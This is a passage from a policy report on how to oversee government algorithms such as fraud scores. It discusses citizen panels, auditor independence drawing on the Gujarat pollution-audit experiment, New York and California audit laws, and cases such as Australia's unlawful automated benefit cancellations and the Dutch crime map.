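Panel members often become more favourable to AI as they learn about it. JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay about the British People's Panel on AI, reports that members who tried tools such as ChatGPT understood the tools' limits better and felt more hopeful about how people might use them. This is the organisers' own impression, and the rise in hope could reflect better knowledge or a one-sided briefing. The benefits agency could guard against a one-sided briefing by asking a claimants'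 organisation to check it beforehand and printing any objections the agency rejects.

Too little contact with officials also causes problems. Gebauer and colleagues observed that members of East Belgium's first two assemblies received no briefing on existing policies or on the limits of the region's legal powers. Politicians replied to 9 of the 45 recommendations that the measure already existed, and rejected some others because the region had no power to act. The council has since decided to give members an information booklet at the start.

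A benefits panel needs the full audit report directly from the auditors, including how many of the wrong flags planted as a test the reviewers caught. It should also read some anonymised case files. The auditors should draw these at random, because reading only wrong suspensions would give members a distorted picture, and then add a few extra wrong suspensions, clearly labelled. Members can't be expected to check the software themselves, but they can question the people who did, along with a reviewer and some claimants.

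East Belgium's first assembly shows the value of such direct evidence. The pandemic made it difficult or impossible to visit care homes, so members had to rely on invited speakers and on what they already knew.

### Discussion and votes

The facilitators' main job is to keep a few confident speakers from deciding for everyone. In Australia they alternated between small groups and meetings of the whole jury, and often reshuffled the groups at random. The jurors then drafted recommendations in their own words, discussed them together and voted.

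Most panels aim for broad agreement, partly because a small panel can produce a misleading majority by chance. Suppose that 60% of residents would accept the fraud score after hearing the evidence. In a random panel of 24, a majority would reject it about one time in nine, assuming that members don't influence each other. The chance that at least 16 members would reject it is below 1%.

A high threshold also makes the default outcome harder to change. Under a two-thirds rule, nine of 24 members can block a recommendation to stop using the model. If the panel instead had to approve the model each year by two-thirds, the same nine could stop its use. The agency should decide before the vote what happens if neither side reaches the threshold. It should also publish the vote count with the result, so that managers and councillors know if a recommendation to stop failed narrowly, for example by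 15 votes to 9.

The Australian jury's threshold was stricter than it looks, because two members fell ill and missed the in-person meetings. That left 28 for the final deliberations, so any five could block a recommendation. East Belgium's assemblies attach minority opinions to their reports. Attaching them would be particularly useful for a benefits panel, because the minority might consist mostly of people whose payments the agency had stopped.

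### What happens to the advice

East Belgium's assemblies have no power to make decisions, but the law gives them unusual procedural rights over parliament, as Clarenne notes in *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective*. Members present their recommendations at a public meeting with the responsible committee and minister. The politicians respond to each recommendation at a second meeting and must justify any rejection. About a year later, a third meeting covers what the politicians have done in response.

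Gebauer and colleagues tracked all 45 recommendations from the first two assemblies:

| Politicians' response | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted unchanged | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A politician could say that parliament supported 26 of the 45, but only the 15 in the first two rows kept their original purpose. In one of the others, the care assembly asked for several types of nursing course that students could easily switch between. The government said it needed to consult Belgium's other language communities and was worried that standards would fall. It offered instead to make entry easier for students who already had vocational training in care.

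Even when a recommendation was accepted unchanged, that doesn't prove the assembly influenced policy, since some of these recommendations matched reforms already under way. Gebauer and colleagues couldn't tell whether politicians were picking the ideas they already liked. The researchers also link the many refusals on education to the pandemic, which repeatedly interrupted that assembly and caused it to lose members. Those who remained didn't want to delete their colleagues' unfinished ideas, and sent parliament a list of 31 ideas.

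The evidence of influence is better where somebody can name the resulting change. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article from a group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. It credits the care assembly with the councils of relatives that now exist in all care homes. It counts seven recommendations from that assembly that had an effect, while the table shows nine that politicians supported. Carnegie UK mentions a ban on smartphones in schools. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

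The benefits agency could adopt the same duty to respond, with a deadline of perhaps two months. It should use the five categories in the table, because the label "accepted" alone can hide a complete change of purpose. When the agency modifies a recommendation, the panel should make the final decision on which category applies.

### Panels on AI and committees that review live systems

The lottery panels on AI have mostly given general advice. University researchers convened the Australian jury, which made 15 recommendations in ten categories. Its influence depends on whether health services and governments follow them. The RSA's jurors had more sympathy for clinicians who use automated decision systems than for police who use them. This could help an agency predict where it will meet opposition, but the jurors were not reviewing a particular tool. In 2024, Belgium's national panel considered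 what the EU's AI policy should be.

The juries on explanations had a more direct route to influence. HERC reports that their results contributed to the ICO's national guidance, after jurors and policymakers met to discuss them. That guidance affects many organisations at once, but the juries did not check whether any of them followed it.

None of the lottery-chosen panels described here regularly reviews a predictive model in use, and none can suspend one. Nesta's workshops came closest because participants examined two real tools, but their labels were only advisory. The University of Edinburgh has published a report urging the British government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. A permanent assembly could revisit a topic, but with such a wide remit it would have little time to review a single council's fraud score.

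Regular review is more common among appointed bodies. West Midlands Police, in England, and the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019 to advise on the force's data-analysis projects. The committee can question the same project at several stages and advise against it, but the chief constable decides. In Oakland, California, the mayor and city councillors choose the members of a Privacy Advisory Commission. City departments submit their plans for surveillance technology to the commission before the council votes, and later submit annual reports on how they have used the technology. The commission can recommend that the city stop using a technology, but the council decides.

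Members of such committees can build up specialist knowledge and remember what a department promised last year. An expert who has read ten impact assessments will probably spot a gap in another sooner than a new panel member would. But officials or politicians choose the members, who may deal with the same managers for years. They also represent residents less clearly than a group chosen by lottery.

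The benefits agency could use both an appointed committee and a rotating panel. The committee would meet every month or two, follow the audit work and check whether the agency had made the corrections it promised. Once a year, the panel would receive the committee's findings and the auditors' report, then vote on whether the agency should keep using the model. The committee should not write the panel's briefing alone, because it could pass on its blind spots to the panel's 24 members, who would have little chance of noticing them.

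## Keeping auditors and panels independent

The benefits agency has good reason to prefer a mild report. After a finding of 280 wrongful suspensions, it could lose money and its model, and a senior manager could lose their job. Without bribing anyone, the agency can influence its overseers through six ordinary administrative decisions.

| Decision | How the agency could use it | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
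| Choosing the auditor | Hire the firm with the gentlest past reports | An outside body assigns auditors by lottery |
| Paying the auditor | Offer too little to cover reopening files, or hint at consultancy work | A fixed fee from a central fund, high enough for the full job |
| Giving access | Send the manuals at once and the code never | Access rights in law or contract, and a published list of refused requests |
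| Setting the scope | Ask only about data security | The auditor sets the scope, and the agency can add to it but not cut it |
| Commenting on the draft | Ask for "280 people" to become "some claimants" | The agency comments in writing, and the auditor publishes the comments |
| Renewing the contract or budget | Cut both after a critical report | One fixed term, with the money agreed at the start |

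The agency could also influence a citizen panel, even if an outside organisation selects its members, by employing the panel's secretary or cancelling next year's meetings. The city council should therefore employ the secretary itself and fund the panel for several years at a time.

Most of these safeguards have little direct evidence behind them, but economists tested the first two in a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

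### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the system already required audit teams to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for filing false reports.

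Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

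- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. The study calls these back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

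Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new rules.

The worst problem was particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but standard audits cited only 7% for doing so. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. According to the researchers' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), 73% of particulate readings under the old rules were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings.

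Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. Better auditors choosing the new rules therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants also polluted less under the new rules, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. The fall was mostly in water pollution and depended heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

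The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit. In a parallel experiment, the board roughly doubled its inspections of some plants. It cited those plants more often, but the number of costly penalties barely rose and the plants' pollution did not measurably fall.

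Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They doubt that higher fees alone would have changed much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and filed the same reports.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, arguing that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works and that nobody should need an expensive trial to learn that this is better. The same post credits the study with creating momentum for reform. The criticism is fair about the direction of the result, but the old system already had certification and compulsory rotation, two common remedies for auditors getting too close to those they audit, and nearly a third of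 its readings were still falsely reported as clean.

The reform has only partly survived. The board's leaders approved it in 2012, but the court took until 2015 to agree. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the on-site back-checks had still not started in 2019. Officials gave no reason. Without back-checks, a plant can more easily pay its auditor on the side, so the permanent system may work less well than the one the researchers tested. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing.

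### What carries over to algorithms

An outside body could assign auditors to fraud scores by lottery and pay them from a central fund, as in Gujarat. The lottery would be weaker in a small country, which might have only five firms that can audit a fraud model, two of which have sold software to the agency. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year. Gujarat's board was also a public body supervising private companies, whereas a benefits agency is part of the government, so the fund shouldn't be in the same ministry as the agency.

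Back-checks would have to change because algorithm audits are much rarer. If each visit had a 20% chance of being back-checked, a Gujarat team that visited 15 plants three times each could expect about nine back-checks a year. An algorithm auditor who did two audits a year at the same rate would have a 64% chance of getting none. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. Suppose the auditor reopens 299 flags and a second auditor repeats 60 of them, chosen at random. If the first auditor misreported 15 files, the second would have only about a 3% chance of seeing none of them. Both auditors must test the same saved version of the model, or they could disagree just because the software had changed.

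Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer. Two laboratories that test the same wastewater should get nearly the same number, but two auditors who ask whether the agency's fraud score is fair to single parents can disagree without either making a mistake. One may look at the share of suspensions that are wrong, which is the same for single parents as for everyone else, and pass the system. The other may look at the risk that someone entitled to payments is suspended, which is much higher for single parents, and fail it. A bonus for matching a second auditor's result would reward auditors for preferring the same measure.

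An auditor who wants repeat business can exploit this without falsifying anything, by choosing the measure on which the client does well. If the city council or a citizen panel has set the test in advance, the auditor cannot choose the measure. A second auditor can then check the first one's sample and arithmetic, much as the engineering colleges checked the pollution readings.

### New York City's bias audits

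New York City has tried audits that the audited party pays for. Under Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, an employer can't use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one race or gender group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The measure is narrow, since a tool that picked applicants at random would be useless but still have a ratio close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence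 to collect and how to interpret it.

Groves and colleagues counted only 19 audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The paper adds that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is breaking the law. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues also studied the law in *Null Compliance* (2024).

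New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 he called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one, according to a guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

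The comptroller was reviewing enforcement, so his findings don't show whether the published audits were accurate. Their accuracy is worth checking because employers chose and paid their auditors, as they did in Gujarat, though the 29% rate of false audits found there may not apply to New York. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected published audits and raise concerns about the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. They work for an auditing company that has built software for complying with the law, so they know the subject well but also have a commercial interest in it.

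In another audit, the comptroller found that the city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

The main lesson for a benefits agency is that the body assigning auditors should also decide which systems need an audit. If managers can decide that their fraud score is only "decision support" and needs no audit, the auditor's independence matters little.

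### California's register of auditors

Accreditation means that an outside body checks whether an auditor is competent and follows professional rules. California took a first step towards it in September 2026 with AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state must be registered. A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to commission an audit.

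To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services, lists any certifications it has and submits its standard procedure. There is no exam, and the state must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. The register makes it easier to identify auditors and punish the worst ones, but a registered auditor may still do poor work.

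The independence rules cover some of the six decisions. Auditors may not examine systems they helped to build. An auditing company may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the client, had a major role in the audited work in the past 12 months. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access, which should include any code the client withheld.

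The client can still choose and pay the auditor, and AB 1405 states that reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. The auditor must give its report to the client, but the law does not require either of them to publish it. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text bans individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone who signs a favourable report can ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends.

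Certification in Gujarat went further than California's register by requiring particular degrees and experience. The auditors there seem to have been capable, and many did well as environmental consultants. Several of the most reputable told the researchers that they had cut back on auditing or given it up because they couldn't produce accurate reports profitably. A register can exclude unqualified people, but good auditors may still leave the business if clients prefer cheap, lenient ones.

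### Where to put the overseer

| Home | Who usually pays | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme audit institution | Parliament | Picks its own subjects and publishes its findings | Rarely returns to the same system, and usually can't order changes |
| Ombudsman | Parliament or government | Hears directly from people who were harmed | Depends on complaints, and usually can't order changes |
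| Regulator | Government, or the bodies it regulates | May be able to order changes or impose fines | Few staff for many cases |
| Commercial auditor | The audited agency | Specialist staff who can start quickly | Needs the next contract |

A supreme audit institution, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, audits a country's public spending. Of the four, it is probably the hardest for a single agency to influence, but it still depends on what agencies tell it when it works by questionnaire. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, public bodies reported that 58% of the AI systems they had stopped using had worked as well as expected or better. The people judging those systems had usually chosen them, though some of the systems may well have been good. For 35% of the systems they were still using, the same bodies couldn't say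 whether the system met expectations.

An ombudsman can miss people who are afraid to complain. HelloCare reports that some Australian families hesitated to ask for a review of an aged-care decision because they feared it might reduce their relative's support. Complaints from others can still lead to a wider inquiry, as the Australian Ombudsman's later report on the tool shows.

Regulators can have strong powers but too few people to use them. Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 plants. New York's consumer department could seek penalties from employers but seldom identified those breaking the law. A regulator may also be reluctant to fine another public body, since taxpayers would pay the fine.

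Commercial auditors have the clearest conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. But commercial firms employ many of the people who can read a model's code, so excluding these firms would leave some countries with almost no auditors.

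The benefits agency's country could combine the four. The supreme audit institution would manage the fund, run the lottery and publish the reports. Commercial or university auditors would do the technical work. The data protection regulator would receive each report on the same day as the agency, so that managers couldn't hold it back while they negotiated the wording. The ombudsman would tell the auditors about patterns in complaints, which they could use to choose their tests. This arrangement would cost more than letting the agency hire a firm, and would be excessive for a tool that sorts incoming post.

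### How long an auditor should stay

An auditor who knows a system well is more likely to find its faults, but also to have befriended the people who run it. Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed, which suggests that this argument is too pessimistic. But those auditors were measuring chimney emissions, which takes much less involvement than understanding a fraud model.

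Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. Suppose an auditor needs 20 days to learn how the agency's model works and 40 days a year to test it. If a new auditor came every year, a third of the paid days would go to learning. If the same auditor stayed for six years, learning would take 20 of 260 days, or 8%. Six years would also include two of the agency's full audits, which take place every three years, so the auditor could check in the second whether the agency had fixed the problems found in the first.

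Auditors and agency staff could become friends over six years, so the term should not be renewable, and a different second auditor should carry out each back-check throughout the term. A firm that can't win the next contract has less reason to please the agency, although it could still hope for consultancy work. The body running the lottery could ban such work for a few years after the term.

Strict independence rules also exclude the people who know the most about the model. Someone who left the agency's data team six months ago could probably identify its weakest part quickly. They shouldn't be on the audit team, but the auditors can interview them as a witness, without managers present, and then test what they say. Members of a citizen panel need less experience because the auditors supply the technical knowledge.

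### Do weak audits protect bad systems?

Critics of audits argue that a weak audit is worse than no audit. If an auditor checked only a benefits agency's passwords and paperwork, the agency could call its model "independently audited", and a claimant whose rent money had been stopped by mistake would find it harder to persuade anyone that the model was at fault. In Gujarat, industrial plants that broke the law had certified reports of compliance.

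The usual reply is that even a limited audit leaves a record others can use, and some evidence supports this. The Gujarat researchers could prove the misreporting because auditors had to file their readings in a standard format, which let the researchers compare them with the back-checks. In New York, researchers could count the published audits and criticise their methods, and the comptroller could check companies against a clear duty to publish.

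But the agency benefits from a good-looking report immediately, while the record may take years to help anyone. Between the start of Gujarat's audits in 1996 and the experiment in 2009, the board considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry argued that the audits should be abolished because the board had failed to follow up on the reports, but the court disagreed. California's law also allows reports that only the client sees, which leave no public record.

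The reply is therefore convincing for audits that are public and that list what the auditor didn't test. It fails if a narrow audit gives the agency legal protection, for example by letting it argue in court that an audited system is presumed fair. To limit the misuse of audits in publicity, an agency that mentions an audit in a press release or a letter to a claimant should print next to the claim the auditor's list of what wasn't tested. If the auditor had checked only passwords and paperwork, the agency would then have to tell claimants that the auditor hadn't checked whether the suspensions were right.

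## From an audit finding to a suspended system

Most auditors can only recommend changes, so a model can still be running a year after an auditor publishes proof that it harms people. The agency decides whether the finding is serious, whether its own repair is good enough, and whether its staff could manage without the model, and in each case the easiest decision is to keep using it.

Time to interruption includes the time until someone notices a fault, the time the agency takes to act, and the time until people get back what they lost. More frequent audits shorten only the first of these. In Australia and the Netherlands, agencies kept using systems for months or years after a clear warning.

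### Unlawful cancellations in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires many people on income support to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete similar tasks. People who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. A third failure leads to cancellation, after which they go four weeks without money and must reapply. Someone on the JobSeeker Payment would lose at least A$1,430 over those four weeks at 2025 rates. A largely automated, rule-based computer system runs the scheme.

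The law originally required officials to cancel the payment at the third failure unless the person had a reasonable excuse. From 8 April 2022, it permitted cancellation but no longer required it, so officials also had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate. For example, they could spare someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software. The system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, so no official decided whether cancelling was appropriate.

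The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the scheme, had believed that the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked what the new wording would change, but accepted the department's assurance that it would change nothing. Both agencies assumed in their later quality checks that the automation was lawful, so the checks couldn't expose the error.

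Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft of it in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing the pause, and first briefed the Ombudsman in late November.

Before the pause, the system cancelled payments to 964 people without the decision the law required. Some copies of the report show 9,642 because a footnote number runs into the figure. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, roughly 350 came after the outside lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice. Officials might have cancelled some of those payments anyway if they had considered each person's circumstances.

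The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he concluded that the draft advice gave it enough reason to act, and that by continuing it had passed the risk to job seekers. The criticism is fair, because pausing would have meant paying some people for a few weeks longer than necessary, while continuing left people already living below the poverty line with no money.

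The pause was also too narrow. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a related provision, which the department did not pause until 24 September. The 2022 amendment had also given officials discretion over the one-week and two-week penalties, but the department let those continue until March 2025. The Ombudsman's report made no finding on whether these penalties were lawful.

An older fault in the same software lasted even longer after staff found it. In April 2020 the department's IT staff discovered that the system was keeping some people in the penalty zone too long, but the department did not release a fix until August and September 2023. That fix and a related one caused a new error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people.

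### The Dutch crime map after its audit

In its 2022 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the police for not checking their Crime Anticipation System for bias, not assessing its effects on privacy, and collecting data on nationality that the system didn't need.

Two members of parliament asked why the police were still using the system. The justice minister answered on 29 June 2022 that she saw no need to switch it off for the moment, because the concerns were mostly about governance and record-keeping and the police had promised to address them soon (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 3322*, 2022, part of the record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house). She added that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective. She also said that the justice inspectorate had read the code in 2021 and found it clear, although it had taken no position on the Court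 of Audit's concerns.

In November the minister challenged the audit's legal basis, arguing in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 634* (2022) that the auditors had applied the GDPR when a separate law on police data applied. The police had themselves judged that this law did not require an impact assessment, though they were now arranging one or something similar. 160 local police teams were then using the map to predict burglaries.

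The minister had a point, since the auditors had not found any discrimination, the forecasts were about places rather than people, and missing records don't prove harm. But the police had not tested for discrimination, so the auditors couldn't rule it out, and the police could keep using the map for as long as they put off the test. It would have been fairer to give the police, say, six months to test the map for bias and require them to pause it if they had no results by then.

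The police improved the system. After 2022 they stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income and household composition, and at some point they carried out a human rights impact assessment. They began phasing the map out on 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit.

When the newspaper NRC reported this in February 2026, an MP asked whether the system had ever had clear goals, measurable success criteria or formal quality standards. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 1473* (2026), a new justice minister did not answer this directly, but said that the system's exact operational value had been unclear and that the criteria set for it no longer met current standards. The police had decided that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth.

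According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the map's risks were reviewed every year, and the minister counted more than ten university studies of it in the four years before the audit. But the police never had to prove by a fixed date that the map worked.

### What makes agencies stop

In August 2023, the same police force said it had stopped using another algorithm, RTI-G, "with immediate effect" (NL Times, 2023). RTI-G predicted whether people would become violent. The police had planned to re-examine its validity, but doubted its usefulness so much that they dropped it instead.

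Doubts about usefulness are also the most common factor in the largest collection of such cases. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study by the Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Most had more than one reason:

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
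| --- | --- |
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency was concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

These figures suggest that agencies are more likely to give up a system because it isn't useful to them than because it is unfair. Efficiency is therefore worth measuring even in an audit mainly about fairness, since poor results may persuade managers to drop a system when a finding of bias would not.

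The study can't show how often an audit leads to a suspension, because it includes no systems that stayed in use after one. The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching media reports, government documents and websites, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. Eighteen of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Of the 31 systems that agencies used and then stopped, 17 had attracted critical media coverage. Nearly all the systems with a critical government review also had critical coverage. That may mean that reviews need publicity to have an effect, or just that journalists write about critical reviews.

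A court can stop a system even if the government wants to keep it. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that linked records from different government bodies to find people who resembled known benefit cheats. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and several individuals brought a case against it in 2018. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

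The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis, so the ministry could not keep the system going by promising improvements. But the ruling took about two years to obtain, and by then Rotterdam had ended its own trial because the mayor felt it went too far. *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) says it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in the four other areas that used it. Lawsuits also depend on claimants with money and patience, and courts judge only whether a system is lawful, so a lawful fraud score that wrongly stops hundreds of payments could stay in use.

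### How delay adds up

Suppose one faulty update causes all 280 wrong suspensions a year at the invented benefits agency. It affects about 23 people a month until the agency withdraws it. The average wait for an annual audit is six months. Suppose the auditors then take three months to report and the agency takes another ten months to act, about as long as the Australian department took. On average, the fault lasts 19 months and 443 people lose their payments.

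| Arrangement | Wait for the audit | Report | Action | Total | Wrong suspensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audits, slow action | 6 months | 3 months | 10 months | 19 months | 443 |
| Quarterly audits, slow action | 1.5 months | 3 months | 10 months | 14.5 months | 338 |
| Annual audits, action within a month | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 10 months | 233 |
| Quarterly audits, action within a month | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5.5 months | 128 |

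Quarterly audits prevent 105 wrong suspensions but require four times as many audits. Acting within a month prevents 210 and requires no extra audits, although the agency must prepare to work without the model. An agency that has money for only one improvement should therefore choose faster action, unless its managers already respond quickly.

These figures are averages. With annual audits and slow action, a fault that began just after an audit would last 25 months and affect 583 people.

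### Deciding in advance when to stop

An agency can act faster on an audit finding if it has already settled how it will respond. Three kinds of rule could help: triggers that suspend the model, deadlines for answering auditors, and authorisations that expire. The case for these rules is based on reasoning about past delays, not on trials, so an agency that adopts them should track how well they work.

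A limit on wrongly suspended claimants, such as 0.6% of any group, can also trigger the system's suspension. Other triggers need no statistics. For example, the agency could pause a type of decision whenever a lawyer advises in writing, even in draft, that it is probably unlawful. That rule would have stopped the Australian cancellations by March 2024.

A rule that pauses software after a change in the law, until someone certifies that the software matches the law, might have stopped the cancellations before they began. But the Australian officials believed nothing needed to change, so they might have signed the certificate anyway. The rule should require a test. Staff could have entered the case of the person who missed a morning appointment, returned to it that afternoon, and seen that the software gave the official no chance to spare them.

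A trigger should also specify what stops. The benefits agency could stop suspending payments but have its staff keep investigating flagged claims, which would protect people without ending all checks. The Australian department paused too little. To avoid that mistake, the agency should also pause every other decision that relies on the same code or legal provision until someone has checked it.

The Australian law of 2022 also required the head of the department to set up rules to protect job seekers who use its digital services, but it gave no deadline. More than three years later, the rules still did not exist, because the department was waiting for the government's wider policy on automated decisions.

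The benefits agency could have 30 days to respond to a serious finding, and the model would stop automatically if the agency didn't reply. But a reply alone should not be enough to keep the model running. The Dutch minister answered questions about the crime map within six weeks of the audit, largely by relying on what the police had promised to do. The agency should have to pause the model unless it can show the auditors evidence that the finding is wrong, or a repaired model that passes the cases it failed before.

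Unelected auditors would gain the power to shut down a public service, and they can be mistaken. That is a good reason to let elected politicians set the rules and overrule a suspension. The city council could vote publicly to keep the model running for another 60 days and give its reasons. Councillors who voted for this would share responsibility for any suspensions the model wrongly caused in that time, so few would probably do it lightly.

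Triggers and deadlines apply only once there is a finding, so they do little about a system like the crime map, for which there was no proof of harm and little proof of benefit. If an authorisation expires after two years, the agency must justify the system again, much as US agencies must justify their waivers each year under M-25-21.

Renewal can become a formality, particularly if the agency both writes the evidence and approves it, so someone outside the agency, such as the council or a citizen panel, should decide whether to renew. They need to know what the agency achieved with the model and what it could have achieved without it. A useful system could also expire because a committee postponed its meeting, so one short extension is reasonable. After that, the agency has to be able to work without the model.

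### Working without the model

Agencies often argue that stopping a system would hurt the public. The Dutch agency for identity data made this argument about the software that checks passport photographs, in a reply published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit. The agency warned that if the software stopped, people whose photographs didn't meet international standards could have trouble at borders. It had also received no complaints about the software. But the agency could not verify the software's judgements, so it had no good way to know how many unsuitable photographs were already getting through.

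Suspending a system can be costly even if the system is unlawful. Starting in 2013, the Dutch benefits office used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check. It stopped in July 2020 because the model did not comply with the GDPR, and the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* points out that the office needs more people to check applications without the model. An agency that hasn't budgeted for the extra staff has a strong reason to dispute the next audit finding.

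If an update caused the fault, the simplest fallback is to return to the last version that passed its tests. This would suit a child-welfare score, because without a score hotline staff could miss a child in danger. It only works if the agency has kept the old version and can still run it, and if the fault was not there from the start, as it was in the Dutch probation service's OXREC.

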